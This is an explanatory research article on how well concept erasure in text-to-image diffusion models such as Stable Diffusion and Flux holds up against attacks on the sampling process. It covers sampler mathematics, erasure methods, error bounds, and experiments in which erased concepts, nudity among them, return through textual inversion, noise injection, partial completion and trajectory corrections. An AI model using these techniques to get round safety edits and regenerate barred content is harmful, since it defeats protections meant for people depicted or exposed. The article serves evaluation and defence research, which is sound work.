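# Robustness of Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models to Attacks on the Sampling Process

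## How diffusion models sample images and how concepts are erased from them

Concept erasure means changing a trained image model, or the way it samples, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as an object, a painter's style, a real person's face, or nudity. An alternative is to filter the training images and retrain the model from scratch. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is expensive and that existing filters can miss a large share of the unwanted images.

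Most tests of concept erasure vary the prompt. But a text-to-image diffusion model also takes in random noise, which it turns into an image over tens of steps. Changing the noise, the intermediate states or the steps themselves can sometimes make the model generate an erased concept, such as a church, from an ordinary prompt. This is called a sampling-trajectory attack, and it may succeed even when a search over prompts fails to recover the concept.

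### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most erasure research, is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed the design. An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into an image. The diffusion process runs on latents, which takes far less computation than running it on pixels.

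Training mixes a clean latent $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (independent random numbers from a bell curve):

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 0 to $T$, often 1,000. The share of signal left at step $t$ is $\alpha_t$ (written $\bar\alpha_t$ in many papers), which falls from 1 at $t=0$ to almost 0 at $t=T$, where the latent is almost pure noise. A neural network called the noise predictor, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, estimates the noise from the noisy latent $x_t$, the step number and the prompt $c$. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error of the estimate.

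Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws a starting noise $x_T$, which the seed fixes, and removes noise step by step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave the deterministic rule known as DDIM:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

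The first formula subtracts the estimated noise to get $\hat{x}_0$, a guess at the finished latent. The second adds most of that noise back to reach the slightly lower noise level of step $t-1$. For example, if the latent is a single number, $x_t=1$, with $\alpha_t=0.25$, $\alpha_{t-1}=0.36$ and an estimated noise of 0.5, the guess at the finished latent is about 1.13, and the next state is $0.6\times1.13+0.8\times0.5\approx1.08$. The network then makes a new noise estimate from 1.08, and the process repeats until it reaches $x_0$. The sequence of states from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is the sampling trajectory.

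Under this rule, the seed is the only source of randomness, so the same starting noise, prompt and weights always give the same image. Song and colleagues found that one starting noise gives images with similar high-level features whether the sampler takes few steps or many, so the noise determines much of the composition. Because the rule is deterministic, one can also run it backwards from a given image to find a starting noise that at least approximately reproduces it, a process called inversion.

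The stochastic version adds fresh noise $z$ at every step:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)+\sigma_t z,\qquad \sigma_t=\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}}\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}$$

The formula reduces to DDIM when $\eta=0$ and to the older sampler of denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM) when $\eta=1$. Both use the same trained network, so whoever runs the sampler can choose the amount of randomness without retraining it.

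### Guidance and velocity

Sampling with the prompt alone tends to give images that match it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthened the match by having one network learn two predictions. During training they dropped the conditioning label at random, so that the network also learned to denoise with an empty label, written $\varnothing$; in a text-to-image model the empty caption plays this part. At each sampling step the two predictions then combine:

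$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

A guidance scale $s$ of 1 gives the conditional prediction. Larger values push images further toward the prompt but make them less varied.

A noise prediction approximates the gradient of the log-density of noisy latents, with its sign reversed and scaled by the noise level. The negative of the bracketed difference between the two predictions therefore points roughly towards latents for which the prompt is a more likely description. Ho and Salimans warn that this interpretation is exact only if the predictions are perfect, and that for a real network the difference may not be the gradient of any classifier. Several erasure methods still rely on this approximation.

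Newer models replace the noise predictor with a velocity predictor. Liu and Gong (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, introduced rectified flow, which learns to carry noise to data along paths as straight as possible. Flux, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Stable Diffusion 3 both use it. In the notation of *ConceptAttention* (2025) the noisy latent is a straight mixture, $z_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ now between 0 (image) and 1 (noise). The velocity along that line is $\epsilon-x_0$. The network estimates it as $v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, and one simple sampling step of length $\Delta$ is

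$$z_{t-\Delta}=z_t-\Delta\,v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The two forms carry the same information, since $z_t-t\,v_\theta$ estimates the clean latent and $z_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$ estimates the noise. *BEM* (2026) explains that the actual path is still not quite straight because the network can at best learn an average over all pairs of noise and image whose lines cross at the same point. Changing the prompt changes the velocity at a fixed latent just as it changes a noise prediction, so guidance carries over. This basic sampler has no noise term that could be increased, and the starting noise is again the only source of randomness.

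### What the erasure methods change

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues proposed in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), fine-tunes the noise predictor with guidance turned against the concept. The aim is a model whose images $x$ have probability

$$P_{\theta^*}(x)\propto\frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $c$ is the concept, say "church", $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the weights before and after, and $\eta$ (unrelated to the sampler's $\eta$) sets the strength. The more an image looks like a church, the less probable it becomes. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

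$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c)\leftarrow\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

This is the guidance formula with a negative scale. Gandikota (2023) amplified the bracketed difference tenfold for several prompts and decoded it into pictures. The pictures showed the concepts' styles and attributes, which is why subtracting the difference works. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, while ESD-u trains the other layers.

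Ablating Concepts (AC) also fine-tunes the model, but towards an anchor, which is a harmless prompt related to the unwanted one. The network is trained to respond to the unwanted prompt as the original model responded to the anchor, so that "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" gives the prediction for "a painting". *Set You Straight* (2025), which describes anchor-based methods, notes that in fine-tuning generally, the prompted and unprompted predictions share weights, so training one shifts the other unless the loss prevents it.

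Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. In a cross-attention layer, the queries $Q$ come from the latent, and the keys $K=W_K\,\tau(c)$ and values $V=W_V\,\tau(c)$ come from the text embedding, where $\tau$ is the text encoder. The layer returns $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt d)\,V$, a mixture of the values weighted by how well each key matches the query, where $d$ is the key dimension. UCE computes new matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in closed form so that the erased concept's embedding produces the keys and values of something else, while those of a list of protected concepts change as little as possible. RECE looks for embeddings that still regenerate the concept after this edit and repeats the edit for them. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) observes that neither method transfers directly to Flux, because rectified-flow transformers process text and image in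 a joint attention block and have no separate cross-attention to edit.

Two blunter methods try to remove the model's ability to generate the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its prediction error on images of the concept, the reverse of ordinary training. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to generate the concept better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Other methods, such as STEREO, combine fine-tuning with a search for adversarial prompts.

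Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) works during sampling and doesn't change the model's weights. At each step, it subtracts a guidance term that points towards a description of unsafe content from the noise estimate. A scaling function applies this term only where the image is moving towards that content. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that this direction is too coarse, so weak guidance leaves the content in place and strong guidance damages harmless features.

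### Avoidance and removal

Prompt attacks first raised doubts about what erasure achieves, and three of them serve as standard comparisons. Textual inversion learns an artificial word embedding from a few example images of the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk optimises the prompt's tokens against the erased model. Ring-A-Bell searches for words whose text encoding is close to the concept, and needs no access to the image model under attack.

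Pham and colleagues applied textual inversion to seven erasure methods. Averaged over ten object classes, an image classifier recognised the object erased by ESD in 0.2% of images with the ordinary prompt and 60.1% with the learned embedding. For UCE, the figures were 2.9% and 59.4%. They concluded that the methods work more like a filter on inputs than removal of the concept. One concern is that textual inversion itself puts the concept into the model through the example images. To test this, they trained small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one with a digit left out, and textual inversion did significantly worse on the missing digit. This result answers much of the concern, but not all of it for a large model that has seen many related things.

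Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) give two accounts of erasure in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. In avoidance, the edit interferes with the guidance process, so the prompt steers away from a concept the model can still draw. In removal, guidance still works, but the model has become unlikely to draw the concept under any conditions, and a prompt for it produces a related concept instead. The conference version describes removal as lowering the concept's "unconditional likelihood". For example, avoidance lowers the probability of a church given the prompt "church", while removal lowers it regardless of the prompt. An erased model's residual capacity is the probability it still assigns to images of the concept.

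ESD's formula describes removal, since it lowers the probability of every church-like image. But its training target concerns the prediction for the prompt "church", and predictions for other prompts need not change with it. Lu and colleagues therefore place ESD nearer to avoidance. The table below gives their results for prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept, and the last shows accuracy on concepts that should have survived.

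| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

All six erasure methods appear to work when tested with the ordinary prompt. Their results differ widely under textual inversion, and how robust RECE appears depends on the attack. Gradient ascent resists attacks best, but it also does the most harm to the model's handling of everything else, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model rather than from erasing the concept.

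The accounts imply different outcomes when the sampler is disturbed. If a method only avoids churches, its steering has to work along the usual sampling path. Pushing the latent off that path may bring it to a region where the network still completes churches, and the original prompt should then be enough to produce one. If the method has removed churches, a disturbed trajectory should end at a nearby image that is still probable, perhaps another building, whichever route it took.

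Removal and avoidance also differ in what the model draws in place of the concept. Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of each edit while prompting with the concept's name. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while those edited with ESD produced varied images close to what the model draws with no prompt. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an avoiding model can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too, and that some methods behave like removal in one test and avoidance in another, so it seems safer to treat the two as ends of a scale.

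### Who can disturb the sampler

Someone who has downloaded the weights controls the entire sampling process, including the starting noise, every intermediate latent, the number of steps, the noise term and the guidance, even if the developer has kept the training secret. Black Forest Labs has not disclosed the data or schedule behind FLUX.1, yet *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) reconstructs its sampling procedure from the public inference code. SLD offers little protection against someone with the weights, because they can delete its extra guidance term.

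Someone who has the model's weights can also retrain it. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, fine-tuned models that UCE and ESD had edited and found that erased concepts often returned with good fidelity after light training. For an attacker who only wants the concept back, this may be simpler than manipulating the sampler. Pham and colleagues therefore rule it out in their threat model, where the attacker may read the weights, know the erasure method and have example images, but may not change the weights. This restriction gives better evidence, because fine-tuning on pictures of churches teaches the model about churches, so their return proves less about what the erasure left behind. Random noise added during sampling carries no information about churches, so any church that appears must come from the weights. Searches that use example images or a separate classifier supply some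 information about the concept, so their evidence is stronger than fine-tuning's but weaker than random noise's.

The user of a hosted service controls much less of the sampling process than someone who has the weights. The service may let the user set only the prompt, or also the seed, an input image and a few settings such as the guidance scale. A seed lets the user choose among the starting noises the service can generate, but not construct one. An input image can give more control, because some image-to-image tools add noise to it and denoise from there, so the user in effect supplies an intermediate state. An attack that needs gradients through the network or a hand-made starting noise therefore provides much evidence about the weights but little about the risk from such a user.

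### What the measurements can hide

Papers on concept erasure often report two rates, both of which depend on the detector used to find the erased concept in images. The attack success rate is the share of attacked prompts for which the detector finds the concept in the resulting image. The leak rate is the share of unattacked samples in which the detector finds the concept.

For objects, the detector is usually a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and an image counts if the concept is the classifier's top prediction. The resulting score should be compared with the unedited model's. Pham and colleagues found that unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 79.6% on churches but only 6.4% on cassette players. Textual inversion brings an ESD model's score on cassette players back to 6.2%, which is low but nearly matches the unedited model. Context can also inflate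 accuracy. In tests where a model fills in a masked part of a photograph, Lu and colleagues gave the classifier the whole picture, including the surroundings, which the model had not generated.

The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches a text, using a network trained to match pictures with captions. An image can score higher for resembling a concept even if it doesn't show that concept, so CLIP scores and classifier accuracy can rank erasure methods differently. Among the seven methods Lu and colleagues compared under ordinary prompts, gradient ascent had the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept (24.3, against 20.9 for ESD-u), which would make it the worst eraser, but it was second best by classifier accuracy. It would explain both results if gradient ascent replaced the concept with something similar that isn't an instance of it.

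To measure nudity, most papers use NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, often on images generated from the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark. Many of these prompts contain no explicit words. When Pham and colleagues ran the full set through unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet flagged 382 images, about 8%. If an erased model produces flagged images on 2% of the prompts, erasure has therefore reduced the rate from 8% to 2%. The count also depends on the detector's confidence threshold and on whether a paper counts images or body parts.

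The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is used to check that erasure has not ruined the model in general. It uses features from an image classifier to compare the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. It is almost insensitive to leaks, since a church in one image out of fifty would hardly change the average. Guidance affects FID directly by trading variety for quality, so an erased model and an unedited one can be meaningfully compared only at the same guidance scale. Ho and Salimans also raised the concern that methods that steer images along a classifier's gradients may improve FID simply because they fool classifiers.

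## Theory: how small errors at each step add up

Erasure may change each sampling step only slightly, so its effect on the image depends on how the changes combine. The same is true of an attack that adds a small correction to each step of an erased model. Two bounds limit the total effect, one for samplers that add fresh noise and one for samplers that don't.

Errors don't necessarily grow over many steps, because later steps can shrink them. *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (2023) criticises earlier papers for inferring that errors accumulate just because the steps form a chain, and proposes a theory that separates the error of one step from the cumulative error. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, point out that this theory requires the learned score (the model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density)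 to have an exact assumed form. The two bounds below follow from the sampling rules and don't require this assumption.

### Samplers that add noise

A stochastic sampler draws each new state from a Gaussian whose mean the network determines. Let $m_t(x)$ be that mean for the original model in state $x$, and $m^*_t(x)$ the mean for the erased model. Both samplers use the same step noise $\sigma_t$.

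The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average, over draws from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and its unit is the nat. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it equals the squared distance between the means over twice the variance. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between the erased model's trajectories $P^*$ and the original's $P$ is

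$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim P^*}\!\left[\frac{\lVert m^*_t(x_t)-m_t(x_t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

The starting noise contributes nothing, because both models draw it from the same distribution. This identity is the discrete form of Girsanov's theorem, which gives an integral for samplers in continuous time. The identity is exact for any two networks, as long as every step adds some noise.

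The stochastic sampling rule turns a change in the noise estimate into a change in the mean:

$$m^*_t-m_t=k_t\,(\epsilon_{\theta^*}-\epsilon_\theta),\qquad k_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}}$$

For example, if the latent is a single number, with $\alpha_t=0.25$, $\alpha_{t-1}=0.36$ and the noise of the DDPM sampler, then $\sigma_t\approx0.51$ and $k_t\approx-0.42$. An edit that changes the noise estimate by 0.1 moves the mean by 0.042, about 0.083 of the step's standard deviation, and adds 0.0034 nats. A real latent has thousands of numbers, and their contributions also add up within each step.

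A viewer sees only the last state of the trajectory. Discarding the earlier states cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between final images is at most the sum above. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) gives the continuous-time version, in which the divergence at the endpoint is at most half the squared score error accumulated along the learned model's paths.

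Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of any outcome $A$, such as "the image shows a church":

$$|P^*(A)-P(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)}$$

A total of 0.02 nats can change the rate at which churches appear by at most 10 percentage points. Above 2 nats, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality no longer limits the change.

### A random walk of fifty steps

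An idealised random walk shows how quickly the terms accumulate. The walk starts at zero and takes 50 steps, each drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A second walk is the same except that the mean of every step is shifted by 0.1. Each step adds $0.1^2/2=0.005$ nats to the KL divergence between the two walks, so the total is 0.25 nats.

The shifts sum to 5 and the standard deviation of the endpoint is $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$, so the endpoint moves by 0.71 standard deviations. This raises the probability of an outcome at least 3 standard deviations from the original mean, in the direction of the shift, from 0.135% to about 1.1%, an eightfold increase. The best possible guess at which walk was taken would be right 52% of the time given a single step and 64% of the time given the endpoint.

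Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 35 percentage points on the rise here, while the actual rise is about one point. The bound is loose for rare outcomes because it must hold for every possible outcome. Applying the limit of 0.25 nats directly to the two possibilities "outcome" and "no outcome" gives a tighter ceiling of about 8%.

If each step adds the same small shift, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. The shift can also be spread across the latent so that each number changes very little. In a latent of 10,000 numbers, moving every number by a thousandth of the noise's standard deviation at each step shifts the whole latent by 0.1 standard deviations along one direction. The shift and noise along that direction then accumulate over the steps in the same way.

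The shifts add up this way only if they have the same sign. If they alternate between $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, the divergence between trajectories is still 0.25 nats, but the endpoint doesn't move. Khelifa and colleagues show that score errors in a diffusion model can cancel in the same way, and define an observability coefficient that measures how much of the error along the path remains visible at the end. It equals 1 for the steady walk and 0 for the alternating one. They prove that for small errors, under conditions that stop rare trajectories from dominating, the endpoint must differ by an amount proportional to this coefficient times the squared error.

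They also injected artificial errors into a sampler for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Errors that depended on the current state were more visible in the final image than errors that depended only on the time step. Editing a network's weights generally produces errors of the first kind, so these errors seem unlikely to cancel completely.

Real samplers also rescale the state between steps. Suppose the walk multiplies its current value by 0.9 before each step. The path divergence is again 0.25 nats, but the first shift shrinks to 0.6% of its size by the end. This shrinking, called contraction, makes late errors count for more than early ones. The endpoint moves by only 0.43 standard deviations, and the probability of the rare outcome rises to 0.5% instead of 1.1%.

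### Samplers without a noise term

The divergence formula divides by $\sigma_t^2$, so it does not apply to DDIM with $\eta=0$ or the basic rectified-flow sampler, where $\sigma_t=0$. For these samplers, one can instead track the distance between two trajectories that start from the same noise.

Let $e_k$ be the distance between the original and erased models' states after $k$ steps of length $\Delta$. At the next step their velocities differ for two reasons. The edit has changed the velocity at a given state, by at most $\delta_k$, and the two models are no longer at the same state. If the original velocity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

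$$e_{k+1}\le(1+\Delta L)\,e_k+\Delta\,\delta_k$$

Both trajectories start at the same point, so $e_0=0$. Applying the inequality $N$ times gives

$$e_N\le\Delta\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1+\Delta L)^{N-1-k}\,\delta_k$$

This is a discrete form of Grönwall's inequality. It multiplies each error by a factor that grows with the number of steps remaining, so the earliest errors can grow the most. With 50 steps of length 0.02 and $L=3$, the first error can grow 17-fold, while the last doesn't grow at all. If every $\delta_k$ is 0.1, the endpoint can move by up to 0.58, compared with 0.1 without the amplification.

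The constant $L$ has to hold for every pair of states, including pairs the sampler never reaches, and for a large network it could be high enough to make the bound useless. The bound also ignores contraction, in which a step brings neighbouring states closer together. If each step instead brought them 6% closer, the first error would shrink to about 5% of its size and the limit on the endpoint's movement would fall to 0.03. A real velocity field probably pulls states together where the outcome is settled and pushes them apart where two outcomes are still possible.

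### Which errors fade

For stochastic samplers, theory can be more specific about where contraction helps. In earlier analyses, the bound on output error grew with the square root of the length of the noising process. Giapitzakis and colleagues trace this growth to the part of the analysis that goes from whole sampling paths to their endpoints. That part is pessimistic because later sampling steps may damp early errors. They replace the earlier bound with one that depends on the outcome of interest.

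For example, let $f_t(x)$ be the probability that a sampler in state $x$ at time $t$ will go on to produce a church. Let $\varepsilon^2$ limit the mean squared difference between two samplers' drifts, the systematic part of their motion, averaged over the states that the first sampler visits. In units where the noise variance grows by 2 per unit of time, running the samplers for time $T$ gives church probabilities that differ by at most

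$$\varepsilon\int_0^T\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f_t(x_t)\rVert^2}\;dt+\frac{\varepsilon^2T}{4}$$

The gradient $\nabla f_t$ measures how much a small change in the latent alters the chance of generating a church. An error made when this gradient is near zero has little effect, however early it comes. The mean squared gradient is provably half the rate at which the variance of $f_t$ grows. That variance is zero while every state has the same chance of becoming a church, and highest once each state is certain either to become one or not to. The sampler is therefore sensitive to errors only during the steps that determine whether the image will show a church.

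A stronger result holds when the distribution of images is well connected, meaning that it satisfies a condition called the Poincaré inequality. The main error term then stops growing with the length of the process. When images fall into separate groups, the guarantee is weaker. Properties with the same average in every group stay accurate, but errors in the groups' relative sizes may still accumulate. If churches form such a group, the rate of churches could drift in this way. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that the rate must drift.

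It is uncertain how far this carries over to Stable Diffusion or Flux. The stronger result assumes that the sampler approximately reverses a noising process. This may not hold with guidance because, as Ho and Salimans warn, a guided prediction need not be the score of any noised distribution. The divergence identity, the Grönwall bound and the bound with $\nabla f_t$ don't need that assumption, though the last does need smooth drifts and steps small enough to treat time as continuous. Giapitzakis and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the accumulation other researchers have observed on ImageNet comes mainly from errors in the network or from the finite number of steps.

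### Erasure as a sum of deflections

A weight edit can affect the image only by changing the model's predictions, so it works as a sum of deflections whether it produces avoidance or removal. Suppose that an edit reduces the share of images showing a church from 80% to zero under a 50-step stochastic sampler. By Pinsker's inequality, its deflections must total at least $2\times0.8^2=1.28$ nats. If they are equal, each must be at least 0.23 of the step's standard deviation. An edit whose deflections partly cancel would need a larger total.

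Guidance multiplies the deflections. If an edit changes only the prediction made with the prompt, a guidance scale of 7.5 makes the change in the combined prediction 7.5 times larger and its contribution to the divergence 56 times larger. A modest change to the network can therefore have a large effect on the image.

Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revoking Amnesia*, measured deflections in FLUX.1 [dev] after three methods erased nudity. They ran the original and erased models with the same seeds and prompts for 28 sampling steps. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and erased velocities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. EraseAnything was made for rectified-flow models.

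| Step index | ESD | AC | EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 26 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 27 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

ESD turns the velocity by 32° at index 0 and 59° at index 27, while AC turns it by 9° and 32°. If the velocities before and after erasure had equal lengths, the change at index 0 would be 55% of that length for ESD and 15% for AC. So "small deflections" describes AC reasonably well, but ESD changes even a single step considerably.

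The rising deflection is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues don't state whether index 0 is the first sampling step or the last. Their algorithm counts time down from noise to image, which would make 0 the last step, but sampling code usually numbers steps in the order they run, so 0 seems more likely to be the first. If it is, both models have the same latent at index 0, because they start from the same seed, and the first figure measures only the effect of the edit. The later figures may also reflect accumulated differences between the trajectories, since Gao and colleagues don't say whether they compared both networks at the same latent throughout.

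Gao and colleagues conclude that erasure steers the trajectory without deleting the concept. The deflections can't establish this, because a model that had lost the concept would also predict different velocities. The size of the deflections also doesn't track how well the erasure works. Gao and colleagues attribute EraseAnything's better erasure to its larger deflections, but in their test with unattacked prompts, a detector found nudity in 29% of EraseAnything's images, against 15% and 21% for two versions of ESD. The rate was 32% for AC, which had much smaller deflections than EraseAnything, and 44% for the unedited model. The paper doesn't give similarities for unrelated prompts, which would help show how much of the deflection is specific to the concept.

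Their stronger argument is that corrections during sampling can bring the concept back, which they test with an attack called RevAm. The random walk example supports this, since 50 shifts of $-0.1$ exactly cancel 50 shifts of $+0.1$, and each correction is as hard to notice as the shift it cancels. An attacker who could read the original model's velocities could undo any edit this way, but would then not need the erased model.

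Without the original model, it is hard to find the right direction for the corrections. In a latent of 10,000 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with any given direction, so only about 1% of a random push is in the useful direction. A classifier, an example image or the erased model's own guidance signal can supply a better one. The total correction required also depends on the erased model's residual capacity. It must be larger when the model is less likely to generate churches, so leak counts can be used to estimate the minimum effort an attack needs.

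### What an average training loss leaves out

A low training loss is weak evidence that corrections will fail, because the loss is an average over the latents and prompts used in training, and an attack can take the sampler to others. Suppose the squared error is 0.01 on nearly all states but 100 on one state in 10,000. The average is then about 0.02, but the error is 100 if an attack steers the sampler into one of the rare states.

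The bounds depend on which states the error is averaged over. Ordinary training measures the error on noisy versions of real images, which correspond to an ideal sampler's states. The divergence between the learned and ideal samplers depends on the error along the learned sampler's own paths. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the two averages are comparable if the error is small and isn't concentrated in rare trajectories. An attack that deliberately searches for unusual states undermines this condition.

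An example from Giapitzakis and colleagues shows how a model could keep a whole group of images without affecting the loss. One model draws only landscapes, and another draws half landscapes and half churches, with the two groups far apart. Around the landscapes, the second model's density is about half the first's. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes this constant factor, so the two models' scores are almost identical there. A loss measured only on lightly noised landscapes would therefore be almost the same for both models. The difference appears at higher noise levels, where the groups overlap, or when a test starts from a noisy church.

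The claim that an erased model still contains the concept in unvisited states is an assumption, which Lu and colleagues make explicit in a proof sketch about adding noise during sampling. They assume that some latents associated with the concept still produce a weak signal for it, and that ordinary deterministic sampling avoids these latents. The Stroock–Varadhan support theorem, a result about random processes, then implies that added noise can take the sampler near them. They conclude that the concept has a nonzero probability of returning.

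That conclusion is weak, because a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. Gaussian noise can in principle push a latent almost anywhere, so even a model trained without images of churches would have a tiny chance of producing an image that looks like one. The sketch gives no minimum for the probability, and its first assumption includes the claim about residual knowledge, which an experiment would need to test.

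### When a concept becomes fixed

The gradient bound implies that timing matters, and a model with only two possible images shows why. Let a church be the number $+1$ and a barn the number $-1$, equally common. At noise level $t$, the rectified-flow latent is $z=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the best estimate of the finished image is

$$\hat{x}_0=\tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-t)\,z}{t^2}\right)$$

At noise level $t$, the latent $z=1-t$ is in the middle of the range of typical church latents. The chance that it came from a church is 51% at $t=0.9$, early in sampling, 59% at $t=0.7$, 88% at $t=0.5$ and 99% at $t=0.4$. Whether the image will show a church is therefore mostly decided between noise levels 0.7 and 0.4. Such an interval is called a critical window. Before it, the latent contains almost no information about which image will result, and after it, a small change to the latent rarely changes the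 outcome.

The velocity field, $(z-\hat{x}_0)/t$, shows the same pattern. Near the midpoint $z=0$, the sampler draws neighbouring states together until $t\approx0.62$, then drives them apart, towards the church on one side and the barn on the other. After that, a small correction near the midpoint can change whether the sampler produces a church or a barn, while the effect of the same correction far from the midpoint soon fades.

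The window comes earlier in sampling when the two images differ more. If they are at $+3$ and $-3$, the 88% mark moves from $t=0.5$ to $t=0.75$. If they are at $+\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac13$, it moves to $t=0.25$. Giapitzakis and colleagues find a similar window for two Gaussian distributions with different means. Their scores differ mostly around one noise level, where the noised distributions have begun to overlap but don't yet coincide.

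*SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing in Stable Diffusion by switching the prompt partway through sampling. When the prompt changed from "green apple" to "red apple" after just 5 steps, the apple stayed green. When it changed from "fox" to "dog" about halfway through 30 steps, the model still produced a dog. This fits the idealised model if changing an apple's colour, which affects a large area in the same way, alters the latent more than changing the details that separate two similar animals.

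They also used the switching test to choose noise levels at which to train an erasure method. On a scale of 1,000, where higher is noisier, replacing Angelina Jolie with Jennifer Lopez gave a range of 100 to 600, and replacing her with Vin Diesel gave 300 to 900. Sampling moves from high noise to low, so the less similar pair diverged earlier. These are individual examples, and the test needs a person or a classifier to judge which of the two prompts the image matches. It also measures only when the new prompt stops having an effect. An influence stronger than the prompt might still turn the apple red after the fifth step.

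Lu and colleagues tested erased models more directly by letting the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and having an erased model finish the image. With UCE, a classifier found the erased concept in 43% of images when the original model ran 5 steps and 62% when it ran 10, compared with 4% when UCE's model ran every step. For ESD-x, the figures were 38% after 5 steps and 55% after 10. When the original model ran every step, the classifier found the concept in 78% of images.

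The early steps supply information about the concept, so these rates don't measure how often an erased model would produce it unaided. But the partial image isn't enough by itself, since the model edited by gradient ascent reached only 1% and 3% from the same starts. General damage to that model may again explain part of this. The UCE and ESD-x models could still complete the concept from a partial image, even though they rarely began it themselves. With STEREO, the rate was 3% after 5 original steps and 21% after 10, so a test that stopped at 5 would have missed most of what the model could still complete.

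## Experiments that disturb the sampling process without searching

Partial completion gives the erased model a latent that the original model has already partly denoised. A cleaner test lets the erased model run every step and changes only the randomness. Lu and colleagues ran both tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven erasure methods, ten objects (including churches, parachutes and golf balls) and three art styles. Both tests use prompts that name the erased concept, and neither optimises the input.

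The table gives the preprint's figures for the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The unedited model scores 78% in the completion tests.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Noise injection | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
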